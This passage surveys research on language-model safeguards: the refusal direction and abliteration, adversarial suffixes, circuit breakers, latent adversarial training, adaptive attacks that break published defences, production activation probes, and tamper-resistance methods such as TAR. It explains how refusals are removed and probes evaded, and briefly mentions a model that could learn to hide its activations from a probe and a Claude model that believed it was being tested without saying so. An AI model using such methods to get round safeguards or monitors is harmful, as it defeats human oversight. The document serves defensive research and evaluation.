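Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights to suppress the refusal direction, then tested the edited models on HarmBench. The results for Llama 2 7B depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The edited model gave harmful answers to about 23% of requests with its default system prompt, which tells it at length to be safe, and to about 80% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79% with the system prompt and 75% without it. Llama 2 probably still followed written instructions to avoid harm after it had lost most of its own tendency to refuse.

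The edit lowered the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by less than 1% on average. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model's caution may help it answer correctly. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues later saw the same side effect when they suppressed such a direction in newer models (*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2025). Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8, and Llama 3 8B's from 52.8 to 48.7.

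### Refusal without loss of knowledge

Suppressing one signal brought back dangerous knowledge, so safety training had not erased it. Refusal is therefore separable from knowledge, at least in these models. The fine-tuning attacks of 2023 had already pointed to this, but fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it was unclear which change mattered. Arditi and colleagues suppressed only that signal and left nearly everything else intact.

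They also found that the direction already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in base models, before any safety fine-tuning. A 2024 study by Connor Kissane and others reports that base models also refuse a substantial share of harmful requests (cited in Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*). Safety training therefore seems to strengthen something the model had already learned from ordinary text, which would help explain why so little further training undoes it.

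In the preview, the researchers cautioned that "refusal direction" is a name of convenience, and that the signal might represent harm, danger or something that people have no word for. They also did not know how the model computes the signal from a request, or how the signal then leads to the words of a refusal.

### What an adversarial suffix does to the signal

Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study what happens inside a model when a GCG suffix works. They added one apparently meaningless suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat to harmful requests. The refusal signal dropped to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

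This result came from one suffix on one small model, as they acknowledge. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reported that adversarial attacks generally work by suppressing this signal. To defend against them, its training method suppresses the signal artificially and teaches the model to stay safe anyway, so the developer doesn't have to search for a new attack prompt at every step. The method made three open models considerably more resistant to a range of attacks and needed much less computation than earlier forms of adversarial training.

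### Several directions instead of one

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has not held up as a full description. Wollschläger and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, used gradients instead of averages to search for directions that restored harmful answers when suppressed, caused refusals when added, and left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. In the two-number example, suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both control refusal, and so does every mixture of the two with no negative part, such as (0.6, 0.8). These mixtures form a two-dimensional cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cones worked poorly, especially in small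 models.

The directions in a cone could all influence refusal through the same later step, so a cone doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even directions at right angles to each other were not independent, since suppressing one also weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that suppressing either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer, and several directions met this condition. Each was weaker on its own, but in Gemma 2 2B, suppressing four or more together defeated more refusals than suppressing the original direction. Suffixes built to weaken one of these new directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so prompt text can affect that direction too. The study optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which could make the mechanisms look more alike than they are.

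Joad and colleagues asked whether all refusals are alike. A model may decline a request because it is dangerous or incomplete, because it assumes the model has a body, or because it requires a doctor. They derived a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

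Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in wording. A direction derived from questions about the model's body produced reminders that the model isn't human, while one derived from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

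The categories differed more clearly under suppression. Removing the direction for dangerous requests left 30% to 50% of refusals in place in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories had a broader effect, cancelling 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core and that each adds its own features. One direction can therefore control most refusals in these models, even though the mechanism is more complicated.

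The refusal direction is of limited use as a defence, because strengthening it for every request also makes the model refuse honest users. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) proposes a conditional version for models that accept images. It strengthens refusal only when the model's activations already point towards refusal, and strengthens acceptance otherwise.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

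A model may refuse a request because it has classified the request as harmful, but the refusal signal may be separate from that classification. The forum preview mentions an early hint of this from a 2023 study of Vicuna 13B, in which jailbreak suffixes reduced refusals but hardly affected how accurately the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that precedes the answer. Activations at the earlier position grouped requests by whether they were harmful, and those at the later position grouped them by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model was about to answer was therefore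 grouped with other harmful requests at the earlier position, but with requests the model would accept at the later one.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless instruction, then asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the instruction as dangerous. The answer generally stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction.

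The first half of this result is stronger than the second. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum summary pointed out that a push towards refusal might also produce the word "No", so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model's judgement is unchanged. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes a shallow tendency to output words of refusal, and agreed that the difference between outputting those words and actually declining deserves more study.

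With some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports in its conference abstract that even fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A monitor that reads only the refusal signal could therefore miss these attacks, while one that reads the harmfulness signal might catch them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of the second kind, Latent Guard. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it classified 75% of prompts correctly with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. This category was especially favourable to Latent Guard, but across attack methods generally it still performed comparably to Llama Guard 3 or better.

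### What closed developers could have found alone

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the weights of their own models and could have run the same experiments. Researchers had been extracting directions for concepts by comparing average activations for some time, and the preview lists several such papers in a section its authors added after commenters asked what was new. Anthropic had also reported that "sleeper agent" behaviour, a kind of backdoor, seemed to depend on a single direction. One of the paper's authors, Nina Rimsky, was at Anthropic. A closed developer would quite likely have found a refusal direction within a year or two, and one may have found it without disclosing it.

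Because the models were open, Arditi and colleagues could compare models from Alibaba, 01.AI, Google and Meta, which would have been hard for any one of those companies to do. The result was clearly not a quirk of one company's training. Outside groups in Munich, Qatar and elsewhere could also rerun the experiment on the public weights, and they corrected the original interpretation. If the finding had stayed inside one company, the "single direction" explanation might have lasted much longer.

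Outsiders can't check whether a refusal direction also controls refusals in today's closed models, but *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives some reason to expect that one does. It finds that such a direction controls refusals in state-space models such as Mamba, which process text differently from the transformers that Arditi and colleagues studied. A direction taken from a transformer still worked in a Mamba model after a rotation that lined up the two models' activations. But applying a direction requires changing the target model's activations, so customers of a closed service such as ChatGPT can't use it as an attack the way they can paste in a GCG suffix.

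In a later comment on the forum preview, the project's supervisor wrote that the paper had inspired "at least some research within all of the frontier labs", but didn't identify the projects or say whether any of them changed a product. The best-documented response is a training method by Yu and colleagues, who name Arditi and colleagues' finding as the basis of their work. All four worked at Meta, and two were also affiliated with a university. Meta was then releasing its leading models with open weights, though, and a research paper doesn't show that the company used the method in any of them.

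### The origin of abliteration

The same result underlies abliteration, which edits an open model, without ordinary retraining, so that it no longer refuses. Joad and colleagues trace the practice directly to the finding by Arditi and colleagues, whose experiment showed both what causes refusals and how to remove them.

The researchers had considered this before they published. They argued in the preview that disclosure introduced no new risk because people could already undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning, and because the developers of all the models they studied had also published base versions with no safety training. They hoped that evidence of how brittle the safeguards were would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models.

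The supervisor later conceded in a comment that part of this reasoning was wrong, having assumed that anyone who wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one. In fact "there was real demand" for an easier and cheaper method, and users have since uploaded thousands of models with "abliterated" in their names. The supervisor, who has a stake in the answer, still maintains that such models would have existed anyway and that the paper's influence on research outweighs its other effects. Modified models probably would have appeared, since people were already making them by fine-tuning. But the uptake suggests that a cheaper method widened their use, and that effect is missing from an argument based only on what was already possible.

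## Circuit breakers and adversarial training of internal activations

Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction showed attackers which part of a model's activations to suppress. In mid-2024, two other groups used activations for defence, training models so that harmful answers would stay hard to produce even after an attack got past the usual refusal. Both used small open-weight models because their methods require reading activations and changing weights.

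### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) aimed to interrupt a model as it produces a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Three of the group, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, had earlier helped develop GCG.

The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers and the other contains ordinary conversations. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training, and the software compares their activations at chosen layers. Write $r_0(x)$ for the original model's activations on text $x$ and $r(x)$ for those of the model in training. On a harmful text $x_h$, the rerouting loss is

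$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x_h)\cdot r_0(x_h)}{\|r(x_h)\|\,\|r_0(x_h)\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. Training lowers this loss by turning the activations away from their original direction, until they are at right angles to it. On an ordinary text $x_o$, the retain loss is the distance between the new activations and the old ones:

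$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|r(x_o) - r_0(x_o)\|$$

Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). If training has moved it to (4, 3) on a harmful text, the cosine is still 0.96 and the loss has barely fallen. At (4, −3) the cosine is zero and the loss stops pushing the activation further away. On an ordinary text, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives a loss of about 1.4, and the loss is zero only if the activation stays where it was.

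The full objective at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Rerouting gets all the weight at first, and by the end the two terms count equally. The later layers have learned to continue a harmful answer from activations in their original form. After rerouting they receive something they can't use in that way, and the answer breaks down.

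Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer may not produce the internal state that the training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. They also added examples of refusals to the ordinary texts so that the model would keep refusing as usual.

### Results on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B

Zou and colleagues tested the method with requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They compared it with R2D2, the model that HarmBench's developers had trained against GCG. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for some of the ten settings, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

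| Setting | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altering activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
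| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than the Mistral model with circuit breakers, as expected from its training, but PAIR still succeeded against it most of the time. Circuit breakers resisted a wider range of attacks and reduced ability far less. Their results against prefilling are especially good compared with the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues had measured. In one example, the activations had already turned away from their original direction while Llama 3 was processing the harmful opening, before it generated any text.

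The method increased wrongful refusals. On requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. The paper's abstract describes the method as working "without sacrificing utility", which fits the benchmark scores but overstates the result for Llama 3, whose refusal rate nearly tripled. Protection also depended on which harmful examples were used in training. Models trained on a single category of harm were much better protected in that category than in dissimilar ones, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad one.

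In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zou and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained probes, small classifiers that read its activations, on the same two collections of text. If a probe flagged any token of an answer, the software stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. The researchers set the probes to cause about as many wrongful refusals as the circuit breakers did. Across five settings, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the simplest kind of probe and to 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. They noted that this was an easy test because the attacks were not designed to evade the probes.

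### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to withstand the attack. R2D2 generated its attacks with GCG, which searches slowly through tokens. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) attacked the activations directly. Activations are continuous, so gradients can adjust them without a shortlist of replacement tokens.

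Let $f_\theta$ stand for the layers that turn a request $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ for the layers that turn those activations into an answer. For each harmful request, the attacker looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ y_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

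The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the disturbance small. The training step then changes the weights so that the model refuses in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\ y_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

The two steps alternate, and the attacker has to find a new disturbance as the model improves. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers spread through the network, and only at the tokens of the request. To preserve the model's abilities, they either mixed ordinary conversations into the training or penalised changes in the model's behaviour on those conversations. Yu and colleagues' method, which suppresses the refusal direction during training, is similar but uses one known disturbance instead of searching for the most damaging one.

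These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The last column combines refusal training with attacks on the activations and on the token embeddings.

| Measure | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests answered | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
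| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Much of the improvement against GCG and prefilling came from ordinary refusal training on well-chosen examples. Adversarial training made the clearest difference against PAIR, where refusal training alone had not helped. It lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points and barely increased wrongful refusals, even on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in style. On Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

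Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automated judge may have overstated the success rates, because in some cases most of the answers it counted as successful attacks appeared harmless. The two papers' figures also can't be used to rank the two methods, because one group recorded a success rate of 44.5% and the other 19.7% when they ran GCG against the same unmodified Llama 3 8B. That gap is larger than any difference between the defended models.

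### Attacks by people and by stronger search

Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but people who misuse chatbots can send several messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, against expert red-teamers using an ordinary chat window. The red-teamers succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks. They also recovered biological knowledge with possible military uses from a model trained with RMU, an unlearning method on which circuit breakers build. After removing sensitive material, the researchers published 537 of the successful conversations so that developers could test their defences against multi-turn attacks.

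Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their Llama 3 model was fairly hard to jailbreak, but they too had manually found prompts that worked.

The most damaging evidence came in October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr and Carlini had both worked on GCG. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero for the attacks they tried.

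Like PAIR, their attacks repeatedly propose, score and revise prompts. The attacks can do this using gradients, a genetic search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, or a person. The researchers found gradient methods unreliable and recommended the others. Against circuit breakers they used reinforcement learning, which updates the attacking model's weights as it learns which prompts score well. This attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, the benchmark on which circuit breakers had done well the year before.

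Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain the result. However, they set no practical limit on computing power, and they say they aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The 2024 figures may therefore still be a fair guide to how circuit breakers perform against someone who copies a published attack, but they give little indication of performance against an attacker who has time to work on this particular defence.

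Their explanation for the failure is weaker than the result itself. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of known attacks, which tend to fail on new ones. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers precisely to avoid depending on known attacks. But they had chosen the training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench, and nobody had yet run a search designed for this defence, so the criticism of the evaluation is still valid.

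Nasr and colleagues make an exception for training that searches for new attacks as it runs. Such training has given image classifiers real robustness, but only against the kind of attack used in training. Latent adversarial training, which was not among the twelve defences, also searches this way. However, it searches only small disturbances to activations, and a long conversation may produce internal states well outside that range.

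Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker in at least one clear case. The automated search defeated MELON, a defence for models that use outside tools, 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it. People were still the strongest attackers. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human result doesn't show how well a typical participant did.

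### What the released code and models contributed

Zou and colleagues published the code for circuit breakers, and Sheshadri and colleagues published code, trained models and a public chat page. Other researchers could obtain or rebuild the defended model, attack it as often as they liked and know that no separate filter was affecting the result. This let them correct an optimistic claim within a year or so. Nasr and colleagues ask developers of new defences to release their code too and to give people an easy way to try the defences.

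The attack that broke circuit breakers didn't need gradients from the target, though. A text-based search can run against a closed system if its owner doesn't block the attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran their search against Model Armor, a proprietary filter from Google, and defeated it more than 90% of the time when the search received the filter's scores as feedback. For this kind of test, open release mainly helped by allowing unlimited attempts against a target that stayed the same.

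### Activation probes at Anthropic and Google

By early 2026, Anthropic and Google had each described, in a paper, production safeguards that use probes to read activations. Probes had come second in Zou and colleagues' comparison. Neither company's paper reports training Claude or Gemini with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training.

A probe suits a commercial service because it takes very little computation. The model has already computed its activations to answer, so the probe only has to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier.

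Their system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it. The training labels, however, apply to whole exchanges. An exchange that ends in a dangerous recipe may begin with harmless chemistry, and a probe trained to call every token of it harmful would raise false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, to smooth out isolated spikes, and then weight the training error at position $t$ by

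$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and a higher score means more likely harm. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. The training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks most harmful and lets the probe treat the innocent opening as innocent.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38%, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. Circuit breakers had raised Llama 3's refusal rate by four percentage points. That was measured on a different sample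 of conversations, but a company with Anthropic's standards would have found such an increase hard to accept.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence by the standards of commercial safeguards, but it doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. Participants in the same bounty programme had also failed to find one for an earlier two-stage version without probes, and experts outside the programme later found several using automated tools and considerable effort.

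Google's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmful and legitimate requests are much alike. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short prompts could fail badly on long ones. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long text, because ten alarming tokens hardly change an average over 900,000. The design they selected, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, missed only 3%.

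It did much worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, missing 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. They also say, citing Nasr and colleagues, that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Borrowing and resemblance

Google drew on earlier attacks and defences from open-model research when developing a probe that it uses as a safeguard, although the final design was its own. In Google's paper, Kramár and colleagues cite the circuit breakers paper as a source of the simple probes they used as baselines and then improved on. They took the idea of a maximum over short windows from a 2025 study by McKenzie and others. Their test set included GCG-type jailbreaks. They modelled their first automated red-teaming system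 on PAIR, then found that a single rewrite by Gemini worked about as well.

The connection to Anthropic's system is looser. Cunningham and colleagues mention circuit breakers and an earlier paper on latent adversarial training only in their survey of related work, as methods that retrain the model. For probes, they cite research going back to 2016. Stopping an answer when its activations look harmful closely resembles the probe experiment on Mistral and Llama 3, but both could have come from that older research. Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez worked on both Sheshadri and colleagues' paper and Anthropic's system, so the company knew about latent adversarial training directly, but that isn't evidence that the system used it.

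Anthropic's production probe reads the activations of the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic did not need open weights to build it. Outsiders can't subject that probe to the kind of unrestricted search that broke circuit breakers. Anthropic has built an automated version of such testing for itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal of matching or exceeding everything its bug bounty participants could collectively find, and declared the goal met in October 2026 after a comparison on its biological weapons classifiers.

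### Monitoring the model as well as the user

The probes described so far detect people misusing a model, but developers now also want to use activations to catch misbehaviour by the model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only its text may miss more. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

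A model that tries to hide its intentions would be harder to detect than a user with a jailbreak. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists robustness to such a model as an open question, particularly if developers use a probe's scores in training. A model rewarded for a low score might learn to keep its activations from setting off the probe while behaving just as badly.

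Anthropic's researchers have also developed a way to translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They evaluated the method on three Claude models and used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic then released the training code, along with already trained autoencoders for popular open models, which outside researchers can use to check how far to trust the descriptions.

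## Attempts to make safeguards survive modification of the weights

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training protect a model against hostile prompts, but anyone who downloads the model can also retrain it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) ran five fine-tuning attacks on several protected models and then tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on them. The fine-tuning removed the extra protection from a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, on which the jailbreaks worked 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary version.

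Researchers use "tampering" to mean changing a model's weights or activations to remove its safeguards or add dangerous abilities. With enough data and computing power, an attacker can undo any safeguard, and one with a very large budget could train a new model without safeguards. In their agenda of 16 open technical problems, Casper and colleagues therefore aim to make harmful tampering so difficult that fewer people manage it, rather than to prevent it entirely.

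Researchers often measure how hard a safeguard is to remove by counting training steps, each of which is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. People who propose defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders tested defences added after a model's main training, even the best withstood only several hundred steps.

### Training against simulated attacks

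Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, starts with a model that already has a safeguard, which can be fragile. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they used a safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values.

TAR then runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well next time. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times with a variety of attacks. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, the objective is

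$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small when, on average, the attacks fail. The second term, which is much like the retain loss in circuit breakers, is small when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

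Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would affect the attacked weights means tracing it through every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR uses an approximation. If an attack moves one weight from 0.40 to 0.46, it calculates the slope of the loss at 0.46 and applies the correction to 0.40.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and is close to guessing. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39, while 0.97 for one token and 0.01 for each of the others gives 0.17. When they instead maximised the attacker's prediction error, the more obvious choice, the model learned to make the error rise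 sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge from a trained model, on Llama 3 8B using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The benchmark's 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but don't ask for hazardous information directly. Random guessing scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps.

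| WMDP subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did much less to protect refusals than to restrict knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks still worked 63.9% of the time on a TAR model trained to refuse. That model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

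An average across attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA is the best-known example of this approach, which is popular because it takes less compute.

### Repeating the durability tests

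The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) from Princeton and Google re-examined this claim and a similar one for RepNoise, a defence for Llama 2 that pushes activations on harmful answers towards random noise. They attacked the models released by the developers of each defence, at first using the developers' own code.

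RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 after the same attack. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported that two of these failed completely and one partially succeeded. In its best run, each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the level before TAR.

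The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they weren't errors. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

Replacing the developers' training code with a widely used public version also made attacks on both defences more reliable. Qi and colleagues found why some attacks on TAR had failed. The gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. A routine change to the training schedule kept the early updates small, and the attack then worked consistently. TAR therefore still relied partly on an early spike in the attacker's error, which its designers had tried to avoid by choosing entropy.

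In one test, Qi and colleagues evaluated the first released TAR model without tampering with it. WMDP is usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, but they put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full replies. The model scored above 45%, so it still held much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. TAR's developers independently released a second version after finding that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The new version passed this test but often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?"

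Both versions had lost far more than the original evaluation showed:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful instructions answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The last row uses the policy-based instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning study. TAR had made the model more willing to help with general wrongdoing, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its original refusals.

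Qi and colleagues recommend that developers of defences make narrower claims. They compare this to rating a safe, which may be certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a certificate is useful even though no safe withstands everything. A defence that only stops honest users from removing safeguards by accident would also be worth having, provided that its developers describe it that way. The revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

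More recent tests suggest that even using fine-tuning as the standard attack was too narrow. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) tried prefilling and abliteration on defences built to survive retraining. These low-effort methods raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise argues that people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate prompts or activations and may never need to change the weights.

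### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and RepNoise are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. The alternative is to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute.

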